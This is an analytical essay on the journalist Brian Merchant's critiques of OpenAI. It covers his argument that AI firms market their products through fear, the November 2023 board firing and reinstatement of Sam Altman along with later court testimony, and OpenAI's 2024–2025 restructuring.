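# Brian Merchant on OpenAI, Sam Altman and the November 2023 Board Crisis

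## Before the crisis: Merchant's case that OpenAI sold its product through fear (to November 2023)

Brian Merchant is an American technology journalist who has argued since the spring of 2023 that OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, sells its products partly by warning the public about them. In November 2023 the directors of the charity that controlled OpenAI fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and lost control of the company within days. Merchant wrote that commercial power had overridden the board's safety concerns, which made the crisis a test of his earlier argument.

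### Merchant and the Luddites

In 2023 Merchant was the technology columnist at the Los Angeles Times and had already written *The One Device*, a history of the iPhone. His next book, *Blood in the Machine: The Origins of the Rebellion Against Big Tech*, came out that September. He had spent five years on it, so most of the work predates ChatGPT. He now writes a newsletter, also called *Blood in the Machine*, which has more than 45,000 subscribers.

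The book is about the Luddites, English cloth workers who broke textile machinery, mostly between 1811 and 1813, and whose name survives as an insult for people who dislike technology. In his Washington Post op-ed *Why we should all be Luddites*, Merchant (2023) described most of them as skilled machine operators who had first asked for a democratic way to bring in the new machines. Parliament and the factory owners refused. In 99% Invisible's podcast episode *Blood in the Machine*, he explained that the raiders smashed the frames that owners were using to cut out skilled labour and left the old hand looms standing. They most hated having to "stand at their command", working under an overseer in somebody else's factory. Few power looms were running when the anger began, he added, and the weavers were reacting largely to what entrepreneurs promised to do with them, a point that bears on his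 argument about AI. In Current Affairs' *Why You Should Be a Luddite* (2024), he said Luddism means "questioning who machinery serves". When he turned to AI, he therefore asked who controls the technology and who profits from it before he asked how well it works.

### Who controlled OpenAI

Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk were among the founders of OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Within four years its leaders had decided that they needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff. OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit arm, which it called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a ceiling, and everything above the ceiling belonged to the nonprofit. The ceiling for the first investors was 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion.

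The nonprofit's board controlled this company. Investors and employees signed agreements that put OpenAI's charter ahead of their financial stake. The charter commits OpenAI to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*). Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the company, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

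Confino (2023) explained in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* that OpenAI's investors, unlike shareholders in an ordinary company, could not vote out directors whose decisions they disliked, and that the board could dismiss the chief executive without asking them. Karen Brenner of New York University's business school told him it was odd that people supplying so much capital had no "voice or control or oversight". Altman presented the arrangement as a safeguard, telling Bloomberg in June 2023, "The board can fire me, I think that's important."

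Microsoft, the largest investor, had committed roughly $13 billion but held no seat on the board. It paid in stages, and $11.6 billion had reached OpenAI by the end of September 2025, according to heise online's *Microsoft quarterly report reveals double-digit billion loss at OpenAI*. Some of the money also went back to Microsoft. OpenAI had reportedly agreed to spend billions on Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft had been its exclusive cloud provider since 2019, according to *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator. Confino saw this as leverage, since Microsoft could not outvote the directors but could threaten to withhold the computing power their company ran on. The capped-profit form lasted until October 2025, when the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit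 company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests, as OpenAI's *Our structure* explains.

### "Afraid of AI?"

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, on 14 March 2023. Two days later, in Good Morning America's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI will reshape society, acknowledges risks* (2023), Altman said people should be happy that OpenAI was "a little bit scared of this". By the end of the month, Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and hundreds of AI researchers had signed an open letter urging a pause in AI development, and a US senator had wrongly claimed that ChatGPT had taught itself advanced chemistry. Merchant responded on 31 March in his Los Angeles Times column *Afraid of AI?* (2023).

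Merchant began by asking why Altman kept telling the public how much his own product worried him, which executives do not usually do. His answer was that doomsaying "serves your marketing strategy". This was his first statement of the fear-as-marketing argument, that AI companies' warnings about their own products help to sell them, whether or not the warnings are sincere. He reasoned that frightening claims do not scare customers off, because customers are paying for the power that makes the product frightening. The claims also attract attention, he argued, because people will want to try a chatbot if its makers say it might unravel the world.

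ChatGPT was free, with a premium tier at $20 a month, and Merchant doubted that individual subscribers would ever provide most of OpenAI's income. The company was projecting revenue of $1 billion for the following year, and he expected it to seek that money through large corporate deals like the one with Microsoft. He argued that companies could be driven to buy the technology by fear that a competitor would get it first, even if they did not fear the technology itself. Merchant took this point from David Noble, a historian of technology who had studied the automation of factories and workplaces in the 1970s and 1980s. In Merchant's summary, Noble showed that managers bought equipment largely because they were afraid of missing out, regardless of how useful it was.

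Other software firms could try the same pitch, but Merchant argued that OpenAI could expect people to believe it because journalists and academics had spent years treating it as a research institution and had scrutinised it less than they would a business. He called this a "halo of respectability". His example was a working paper that OpenAI had released that month with researchers from the University of Pennsylvania, which estimated that about 19% of jobs would have at least half their tasks exposed to language models. The press dutifully reported the findings. Dan Greene of the University of Maryland objected that OpenAI was using "the new tool to tell its own fortune". Merchant himself overstated the paper when he first described it as putting most jobs at some risk of elimination. The researchers had written of "exposure", which can simply mean that a worker finishes a task faster.

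Merchant also argued that OpenAI's conduct did not match its words. He wrote that a company that believed its tool to be ultra-powerful would not "slap it onto a search engine", as had just happened with Microsoft's Bing. Altman defended early release on the grounds that it lets OpenAI make its mistakes "while the stakes are fairly low". That position is coherent if lessons from weak models carry over to strong ones. Merchant objected that it lets a company with a revenue target judge how high the stakes are. He wanted readers to worry about more immediate problems: biased output, misinformation, and the falling value of work by copywriters, coders and artists who would have to compete with cheap AI services.

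Merchant's column argues more convincingly that fear could help OpenAI than that it did. He quoted no customer who had bought out of fear, and Noble's managers are an analogy. ChatGPT drew its huge audience in the weeks after its launch in November 2022, and Microsoft announced the extension of its partnership in January 2023, so neither can be an effect of what Altman said on television that March. Merchant could answer that OpenAI had a longer habit of showing off its models while urging caution about them, which he described in the same column. But an argument about fearsome power does not explain all of Altman's warnings. The worries that Fortune (2023) collected that June included the caution that ChatGPT confidently states things that are "entirely made up", which is poor advertising.

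Other critics still took up the argument. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* quotes the column in support of the same thesis, and in May 2026 the linguist Emily Bender made a similar case to the BBC, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

### The Hendrix interview

On 19 April Merchant talked the column through with Justin Hendrix, editor of the nonprofit publication Tech Policy Press. In the transcript, which Hendrix (2023) published as *Is OpenAI Cultivating Fear to Sell AI?*, Merchant is noticeably more careful about motive than he had been in print. "I don't know whether it's conscious fully or not," he said of the strategy. He sketched two possible histories. Perhaps OpenAI's people had built something, taken fright and said so. Or perhaps somebody had seen that a laboratory which started as a nonprofit would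 have credibility in hand when the time came to sell. He thought it would take an investigative reporter to find out, and he had "no doubt" that many founders in the field were true believers. (He returned to OpenAI's founding in later work.)

Merchant asserted that there was a feedback loop, in which an apocalyptic pronouncement brings a news cycle, which in turn brings an appearance on *60 Minutes*. He argued that by now OpenAI's leaders had to be aware, at least to some extent, of what they were doing. He said that even Musk's demand that the work stop feeds the loop.

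Without the claim about intent, the argument concerns incentives and effects, which makes it much easier to defend but also harder to refute. If a call to halt AI counts as publicity for AI, no public statement about danger could be evidence against the theory. Only conduct that goes against the company's commercial interests could be, such as delaying a release or turning down a contract.

Hendrix called himself and Merchant "a couple of skeptics" and then argued the other side. He said OpenAI had perhaps been more transparent about the downsides of its technology than any other startup. It had written papers, some of them with academics, on subjects from disinformation to the effect on labour, and had gone out of its way to explain the dangers in public. Social media executives, he said, took about two decades and many subpoenas to do the same. He asked whether this wasn't, on some level,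 what people want technology firms to do.

The launch of GPT-4 supports Merchant's case. OpenAI published a "system card" on safety alongside the model and acknowledged that it hallucinated and could not learn from experience after release. The survey *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) credits the launch with setting an industry-wide precedent for presenting benchmark results, safety disclosures and limitations together.

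Merchant granted that OpenAI "should get credit", up to a point. But he asked why the company was making its most apocalyptic claims, and turning its research proprietary, just when it stood to make the most money. He complained that GPT-4 was suddenly too scary for the public to inspect, yet anyone could use it for $20 a month. In his view, OpenAI had stopped talking about democratising AI and now offered itself as "the safe stewards in the Citadel". Altman had given some support for this reading a month earlier, when he contrasted OpenAI with less careful rivals, as Mollman reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns that other A.I. developers…* (2023).

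Merchant was largely right about OpenAI's secrecy. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, dataset construction and training method, citing both competition and safety. Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told James Vincent of The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", in an interview published the day after the launch in *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*. In 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek had shaken the industry, Altman conceded that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about openness, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'* (2025).

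But Sutskever's candour weakens the fear-as-marketing argument, even though it confirms the commercial motive. Merchant says OpenAI justified closing its research by claiming that the product was too powerful to share. A company using danger as cover for trade secrets would be unlikely to have its chief scientist tell a reporter that danger was the lesser reason. Merchant's column also quotes Sutskever's line from this interview about how easy it would be to cause "a great deal of harm", and applies it to the models OpenAI was then selling. Sutskever had said this would be true "at some point", and was explaining why more capable models should stay closed.

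Merchant's reply, which is about disclosing methods, also doesn't quite address Hendrix's point about disclosing risks. OpenAI published a frank list of dangers while keeping its training data secret. The evidence on timing is mixed. OpenAI was already warning of misspecified goals and malicious users in 2019, well before ChatGPT, but it did so in the announcement that opened the company to investors.

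Merchant made his best point later in the same answer. If the technology is as powerful as OpenAI says, he asked, "why does it have to be a for-profit corporation at all?" He was "intensely skeptical" of that premise, and guessed that AI in ten years would be a variation on what already existed. Models have since gone far beyond that guess, but his question didn't depend on it, because it took the company's claims as given. He thought that if OpenAI meant those claims, it should have stayed open, given academics more time with the technology and released it in small areas first. He answered the argument that future abundance would make up for any disruption by noting that Andrew Ure had promised self-running factories in the early days of the factory system, and that John Maynard Keynes had later predicted a 15-hour working week.

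Merchant guessed that Altman's answer would be ideological, a belief that the market is the best place to release such things. OpenAI had given a more practical answer in 2019, saying that it had to raise billions and knew of no existing legal structure that would let it do so while protecting its mission. That explains why a laboratory set on building very large models needed investors, but not why people so worried about the technology had, in the words of the same announcement, "decided to scale much faster than we'd planned".

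OpenAI's remedy for the conflict between danger and profit was its nonprofit board, which could overrule investors and dismiss the chief executive. Merchant did not discuss the board in either the column or the interview with Hendrix that spring. He wrote in the column that the company had "transitioned" to capped for-profit status, and he told Hendrix that the cap applied to revenue, when it applied to investors' returns. The board had not yet tried to use either power, but it fired Altman seven months after the interview.

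## The firing and return of Sam Altman: Merchant's column and the later evidence (November 2023)

OpenAI's board fired Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. The directors said in a short public statement that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and gave no examples. Four of the six board members voted for the dismissal: Sutskever; Helen Toner, an AI safety researcher; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. Of the four, only Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other two members were Altman and Brockman, OpenAI's president. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman resigned within hours and several important employees followed him, according to the timeline in Fortune (2023). The directors had not consulted Microsoft, whose chief executive, Satya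 Nadella, was "livid", Time reported. Microsoft's shares fell nearly 2% that day.

Murati began working to bring Altman back, and on Sunday the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Late that night Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI research team at Microsoft. On Monday hundreds of OpenAI employees signed a letter threatening to join them there unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. Fortune reported that the signers included Murati and Sutskever, who had posted that morning that he deeply regretted his part in the firing. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Bloomberg's coverage.

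Late on Tuesday the two sides reached a deal, and by Wednesday 22 November Altman was chief executive again. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at that point.

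### Merchant's column

Merchant's column in the Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI's board had safety concerns. Big Tech obliterated them in 48 hours*, appeared before it was settled whether Altman would return. Merchant argued that the dispute was at its core about building and selling AI responsibly, and that investors, Microsoft and employees with equity at stake had decided its outcome.

Forty-eight hours after the firing, the directors still had their formal powers. They could refuse to resign, and they had enough authority to appoint Shear. Merchant was therefore partly making a forecast, which came true within days. If he was right about the reasons, the safeguard OpenAI had offered against commercial pressure failed the first time the directors tried to use it.

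The directors' conduct is harder to reconcile with Merchant's fear-as-marketing argument. Employees complained in their letter that the board had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That statement may have been reckless, but it was not a way to sell a product. Merchant's argument was about the executives, and the firing suggests that at least some of the people with power over them took the charter seriously.

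### Why the board fired Altman

Sutskever gave Merchant's reading its best early support. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* reported that he told a staff meeting the board had acted to keep the company on course to build AGI "that benefits all of humanity", and that some employees concluded the directors thought the company was moving too fast. But on Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the decision had nothing to do with OpenAI's "financial, business, safety or security/privacy practices" and attributed it to a breakdown in communication. Shear wrote on Monday that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

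Lightcap was not a director, and he needed to calm worried employees. Shear's denial is stronger evidence, because the directors had just hired him and he said he had checked their reasoning before taking the job. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated the firing for OpenAI's new board, agreed with him in March 2024. It attributed the firing to a loss of trust and ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development as causes. However, OpenAI published only a summary of the investigation, and the board that commissioned it existed because Altman had returned.

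Toner gave a different account on a podcast in May 2024. She said Altman had withheld information from the board for years and had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She also said he had tried to push her off the board after she co-wrote a research paper he disliked.

Two years later, several of the people involved testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which a jury rejected in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Toner told the court that there was "no one single cause" for the firing. She described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). She also mentioned his manipulation of board processes and complaints from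 two members of his inner management team (Business Insider, quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*).

McCauley told the court much the same. The Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reported that she spoke of "buckets of concerns": resistance to oversight, lies, and worries that OpenAI's senior leaders had raised. She said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

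Sutskever had compiled the longest list of complaints. He confirmed that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote and had discussed it with Murati "for a long time". At the board's request, he wrote a 52-page document and sent it to the independent directors. In it he alleged a "consistent pattern of lying" and said that Altman set executives against one another. These details are in Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). The long build-up counts against rumours that November that a sudden technical breakthrough had frightened the directors into acting.

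Altman denied being dishonest, testifying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." The jury ruled on Musk's claims about the company, so its verdict does not settle whether the directors were right about Altman.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who followed the crisis closely, had rejected the safety explanation long before the trial. In *OpenAI #12*, he called it "a false narrative" spread largely by Altman's allies and by people hostile to anyone who fears that AI could get out of control. In his account, the directors acted because Altman misled them and mistreated employees. He thought safety played a part only as Altman's motive for trying to remove board members. He said later leaks and anonymous sources had confirmed this, and he considered Keach Hagey's 2025 reporting in the Wall Street Journal the most complete version of events.

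Murati's testimony seems to support him. She said Altman told one person one thing and another person something completely different. She said her problem with Altman was not about safety but "about Sam creating chaos."

Yet some of the alleged lies were about safety procedures. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Hagey's book, recounts an example from the winter of 2022. Altman told the board that a safety committee OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one.

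Another example concerned an internal safety board that reviewed new models before release. Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip that review. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting…*). McCauley made the same allegation and identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, in a Business Insider report that SarkariForms reposted as *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*. Hagey had also reported that Altman falsely claimed legal approval. The three accounts are probably not independent, because Altman made the statement to Murati and the others may have learned of it from her. But Murati gave hers under oath, and she had wanted Altman to keep his job.

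Mowshowitz can accept all this and still say that the offence was lying, but lies about a safety review matter more to a board like OpenAI's than lies about, say, office politics. McCauley said the nonprofit structure worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed. She had come to doubt that the board was meaningfully overseeing the for-profit business at a time when "the stakes [for AI safety] were going to get a lot higher". The directors did not build models or run the tests themselves, so if the chief executive misreported what a safety committee had decided, they had no reliable way to tell whether the company was being careful.

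David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the court that a nonprofit board could not accept a chief executive who falsely said that no safety review was required, even if the model turned out to be safe. He was Musk's paid expert, charging $1,500 an hour, and Musk's lawyer had asked him to assume that the allegations were true. His reasoning still holds up, because one harmless release doesn't assure a board that the next will be safe. Sutskever also connected Altman's behavior to safety, testifying that it did not help "any grand goal" and counting building safe AGI as one such goal.

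In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that drew on memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI research executive who co-founded its rival Anthropic. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026), some directors took the documents as proof that Altman, whose job gave him responsibility for humanity's future, "could not be trusted". Tech Brew reported that Amodei had pressed for a clause in OpenAI's charter under which the company would stop competing with a rival that came closer to building AGI safely, and would help it instead. This was the kind of dispute Merchant described, over how to build and sell AI responsibly. But it dates from around Microsoft's investment in 2019, and Amodei had left OpenAI well before the board fired Altman.

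Of the reasons directors gave for distrusting Altman, the complaint about ChatGPT comes closest to Merchant's description. Toner testified that she learned of its release when an employee asked another director whether the board knew about it. Shivon Zilis, who was on the board at the time, said that "the entire board raised concern" about the lack of communication. Zilis now works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. The complaint concerned how OpenAI had put a product on the market, but the directors were angry because nobody had told them, and ChatGPT had been available for almost a year when they fired Altman.

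Merchant was therefore right that safety mattered in the dispute, but he misdescribed what the dispute was about. In the reported testimony, the directors say that they could not oversee Altman because they did not believe him. They do not say that they fired him to stop a product or slow the company down. Their distrust had a lot to do with safety, because the board existed to keep the development of AGI safe and relied on him for information. Merchant could not have seen the memos or heard the testimony when he wrote, but he did have the board's statement, which was about candour, and Lightcap's denial had been circulating since Saturday.

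### Why Altman came back

Merchant's account of who won was stronger. The employees' threat to resign depended heavily on Microsoft. Staff who quit usually have to find new jobs and may lose the work they leave behind, but Nadella's offer let OpenAI's employees move together to work under Altman at Microsoft, which already supplied OpenAI's computing power. The directors could keep legal control of OpenAI but risked having almost no staff left. On the day of the letter, Fortune concluded that Microsoft was "clearly the power player here".

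Employees also had a strong financial reason to want Altman back, whatever they thought of his candour. OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell billions of dollars' worth of shares, and the firing put the sale in doubt.

Other writers read the outcome as Merchant did. The Scientific American opinion piece *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* argued that the nonprofit structure had protected OpenAI only in theory from the technology industry's pursuit of growth at all costs. *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a news report in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, traced years of tension between people alarmed by AI's power and people who saw a chance for profit and prestige. It concluded that the fight had shown that "Silicon Valley's tech elite and deep-pocketed corporate interests" had the upper hand. These writers agree with Merchant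 about power, but they were interpreting the same few days and add no independent evidence that money motivated the staff.

The testimony about why people signed the letter is more mixed. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told the court that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Sutskever said he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. His stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion by May 2026, so he had reason to want it to survive, but he had spent a year thinking about how to remove its chief executive despite that financial interest. Murati said that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

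The three witnesses were explaining themselves years later, and people rarely tell a court that they did something for the money. They are also too few to represent 700 signatories. Even so, people clearly did not always sign because they had confidence in Altman. Campbell's reason weakens Merchant's point about equity but strengthens his point about Microsoft, because Microsoft's offer had made Altman's return the safer choice for someone who worried about safety.

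Merchant's headline leaves out how badly the directors handled the firing. They had 52 pages of allegations but showed none of them to staff. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that Murati pressed them for a fuller justification. Hagey found that the directors felt unable to reveal how much of their evidence had come from Murati. They were counting on her to keep the company calm, but she was soon working to reverse their decision. Toner later said, in testimony quoted in the 凤凰网 report, that Murati had been watching which way the wind was blowing without realising that she was the one who decided it. Murati says she knew exactly what she had to do, and that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted.

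When the directors told Altman he was fired, he asked how he could help and promised to support an interim chief executive, but he changed his mind within hours, according to the Star-Advertiser report. McCauley testified that the directors heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and telling them, "There's been an evil coup." With the board silent, employees who had seen no evidence against Altman had little reason to doubt this claim.

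The directors were also poorly prepared for Microsoft's response. Sutskever testified that he stayed off the internet for most of the weekend and did not at first know about Microsoft's plan to hire Altman and his colleagues. He also confirmed that the remaining directors met with Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, an idea he was "not excited" about. The merger offered nothing soon enough to persuade employees who were deciding that weekend whether to leave.

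Evan Epstein, who directs a business law centre at UC Law San Francisco, told Fortune that people in Silicon Valley tend not to focus on governance, and that "bad governance can destroy a company". If the directors had published even a few documented examples, Murati might have backed them, and the letter would have been harder to organise without her. But they would still have faced an investor that controlled their computing power and employees waiting to sell their shares. The directors' mistakes help explain why they lost in five days, though it is less clear that avoiding those mistakes would have let them hold out for months.

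Altman has described the result much as Merchant might have. In a podcast interview that lawyers raised at the trial, he said that the board had the legal ability to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", calling that "its own kind of governance failure". When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him about the remark, he added that the outgoing board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors, California Insider reported. Both descriptions are accurate, since the directors signed the deal themselves but did so because the alternative looked worse.

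The deal also gave them a little of what they wanted. One of the four directors who had voted to fire Altman kept his board seat, Altman temporarily lost his, and the nonprofit still controlled the company. "Obliterated" is too strong a word for this outcome, though it describes fairly well what happened to Toner and McCauley. Campbell, who had signed the letter to bring Altman back, testified that she later worried because the new directors did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as the people they replaced.

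## From nonprofit to for-profit: Merchant's AI Now report and the restructuring (2024 to mid-2026)

A year after the firing, Merchant returned to the founders' motives, a question he had left open in the Hendrix interview. He was now journalist in residence at the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies. Merchant (2024) argued in *AI Generated Business* that talk of AGI had stood in for a business plan at OpenAI for years, and that the company then used this talk to sell automation to employers.

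### The argument of the report

The report opens at a technology investment event in the spring of 2019, soon after OpenAI created its capped-profit company. The journalist Connie Loizos asked Altman how OpenAI would make money, and he said he had no idea. He and his colleagues had made investors a "soft promise" that once they built a generally intelligent system they would "ask it to figure out a way to generate an investment return". The audience laughed. Altman said he believed it, and Merchant believes him. Merchant thinks OpenAI could get by on such a promise because interest rates had been very low for most of the decade, and investors had grown used to backing companies like Uber and WeWork on the strength of a good story, before they made profits.

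Merchant then goes back to 2015 and argues that Musk and Altman "likely conceived" OpenAI as a hedge against Google. Musk had invested $5 million in the AI laboratory DeepMind and had tried to talk its founder out of selling to Google, which bought it in 2014. He had also fallen out over AI with Larry Page, Google's co-founder. (Merchant names Sergey Brin, the other co-founder, in the report's main text but Page in its timeline.) In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". In November Musk wrote that there was a lot of value in "having the public root for us to succeed".

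Merchant concludes that the nonprofit had a business purpose from the start. It could hold Google back and attract researchers whom Google would otherwise have hired, and it gave Altman a way into Musk's circle. He was blunter as a guest on the podcast episode *AGI Funny Business (Model), with Brian Merchant* (Bender and Hanna, 2024), where he said that Altman had professed to share Musk's fears to become "a remora" on Musk's power.

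Altman's email doesn't establish this. Someone who thought AI was dangerous and inevitable, and who distrusted Google, would have had as much reason to write it as someone who wanted to beat Google to market. Merchant's own timeline gives the safety reading some support. Three months before the email, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Musk's interest in the danger went back to 2012, before Google owned DeepMind. But Altman was already corresponding with Musk about AI when he wrote the blog post and may have been playing to him. Altman could also have had both motives. Merchant elsewhere calls his account "one lens" on the period, and the emails support little more than that.

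Merchant next traces OpenAI's vocabulary through its public announcements. At its launch in 2015, OpenAI wrote of "human-level AI", and in 2016 it said its mission was to build "safe AI". "AGI" became central in the charter of April 2018, two months after OpenAI announced Musk's departure and a search for new funders. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its latest text generator, GPT-2, as too risky to release, but let reporters try it. Wired called it "too dangerous to make public" in a headline. OpenAI introduced its capped-profit company in March, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion to support, in OpenAI's words, "beneficial AGI". Merchant reads the sequence as a publicity campaign in which OpenAI raised the prospect of an all-powerful machine, demonstrated something that resembled an early version, and then went to investors.

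Merchant's best example is the GPT-2 episode. The publicity came a month before the restructuring, and OpenAI had no product to sell, so it gave up little by holding the model back. The charter is a weaker example, because Merchant writes that OpenAI published it "just before" announcing the restructuring, but by his own dates the two events were eleven months apart.

Merchant also claims that OpenAI uses the term AGI most often at "crucial junctures in the company's fundraising history", or when it helps to remind the media of the stakes. He gives examples but doesn't count how often OpenAI uses the term. The largest deal in his account doesn't fit the claim. As he points out, OpenAI and Microsoft did not mention AGI when they announced their $10 billion partnership in January 2023. He then turns to a paper from two months later, in which Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in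 GPT-4, but that was another company's paper and the deal was already done.

Merchant says that OpenAI went back to talking about AGI in July 2024, when it had more than $3 billion in annual revenue, to reassure impatient customers. If he also explained the earlier silence by saying that OpenAI already had ChatGPT to show investors and no longer needed the AGI story, his theory could fit almost any timing.

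In the last step of his argument, Merchant reads "economically valuable work" in the charter's definition of AGI as a description of what OpenAI's customers, employers, want to buy. In July 2024 OpenAI introduced a five-level scale of progress whose top level is AI that can do the work of an entire organisation. Merchant compares this to the fully automated factory that early industrialists dreamed of, which would maintain its output without workers. This extends the fear-as-marketing argument of his 2023 column, since a machine that can replace everyone is both what people fear and the product OpenAI is marketing.

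Merchant put OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2024 at $3.4 billion and its valuation at $157 billion. Its largest customer, the consulting firm PwC, had bought 101,000 seats, and by September OpenAI had a million paid business users. (The report treats them as "enterprise clients", but the figure counts individual users.) He contrasted these figures with computing costs, which one 2023 estimate put at $700,000 a day, and with an investor's calculation that the industry would need $600 billion in annual revenue to justify its spending. Merchant suspected a bubble and could easily imagine companies dismissing generative AI en masse once their trial periods ended. That did not happen, and by May 2026 OpenAI was worth $852 billion, according to the Associated Press (2026). Investors had clearly not lost patience, though a valuation that high doesn't rule out a bubble.

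### Is safety talk marketing?

The report says very little about the board crisis. One of its two timelines ends in 2015 and the other in November 2022, and it never mentions the firing. Merchant cites Toner's May 2024 podcast interview, in which she said the board learned about ChatGPT on Twitter, but only to show that the product's success surprised OpenAI. He leaves out her complaints in the same interview about Altman and safety processes, which bear directly on his column from the year before.

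His only other reference is a line near the end about a nonprofit becoming a company "whose board is purged of safety experts in favor of Larry Summers". The line anticipates Campbell's worry about the new directors' lack of safety experience, but it omits D'Angelo, who kept his seat.

The report appears to contradict the column. In November 2023 Merchant treated the directors' safety concerns as real and objected that financial interests had overridden them. A year later he listed "safe AI" among terms that had been marketing "from the outset". His answer is that it is "immaterial" whether the people involved believe in the risks of AI. He writes that "many clearly do", but that the risks serve marketing purposes regardless.

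The two positions are therefore compatible. A director can honestly fear AI while the company's sales staff profit from the reputation for caution that she gives it. But the directors' sincerity mattered a great deal to who controlled OpenAI, even if it made no difference to what sells, because directors who regarded the charter as advertising would hardly have risked the company over it. A reader who knew only the report would not expect OpenAI's board to have fired its chief executive.

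Merchant doesn't always keep to his own rule, either. He asks readers to consider "the likelihood that the company was never the altruistic venture" it presented itself as, which is a judgement about what the founders intended. On Bender and Hanna's podcast, he said of OpenAI's early promise of openness that "we know now that they were lying too". OpenAI did abandon the promise, but that doesn't show it was lying when it made it.

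Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, gave better support for Merchant's view of the mission. In a declaration opposing the restructuring, he said the company had used its charter as "a smokescreen, something to attract and retain idealistic talent", while the charter put no real check on its growth. Obsolete's *Inside OpenAI's Controversial Plan to Abandon its Nonprofit Roots* quotes the declaration. Markov was one of the people the charter was supposed to attract, so he is a useful witness on recruitment, though he wrote after losing trust in OpenAI's leaders.

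Unlike an advertising slogan, the mission also had legal force. OpenAI was a charity, so the attorneys general of California, where it operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, could hold it to its stated purpose, and they soon had reason to do so.

### The conversion plan and the settlement

In December 2024, Merchant described OpenAI as "explicitly for-profit", with Altman exerting "near-total control". That may have been a fair description of how power worked after the crisis, but the nonprofit board still legally controlled the business. OpenAI's leaders were trying to end that arrangement by turning the business into an independent for-profit company, a plan they pursued quietly until details leaked.

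Regulators, AI safety advocates and competitors objected. In April 2025 a group of legal experts, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees wrote to both attorneys general. Their letter, *Not for Private Gain*, argued that OpenAI was trying to build AGI, "but building AGI is not its mission". The charity's purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity. On that view, OpenAI's need for capital could not by itself justify giving up control, because the charity might serve its purpose better by building less and keeping control.

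On 5 May 2025 OpenAI scrapped the plan (Fortune, 2025). The nonprofit would stay in control, and the business would become a public benefit corporation beneath it. The details took until October to settle. California Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office had investigated both versions of the plan over a year and a half (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). He had won concessions on safety and on the use of charitable assets, and a commitment that OpenAI would stay in California.

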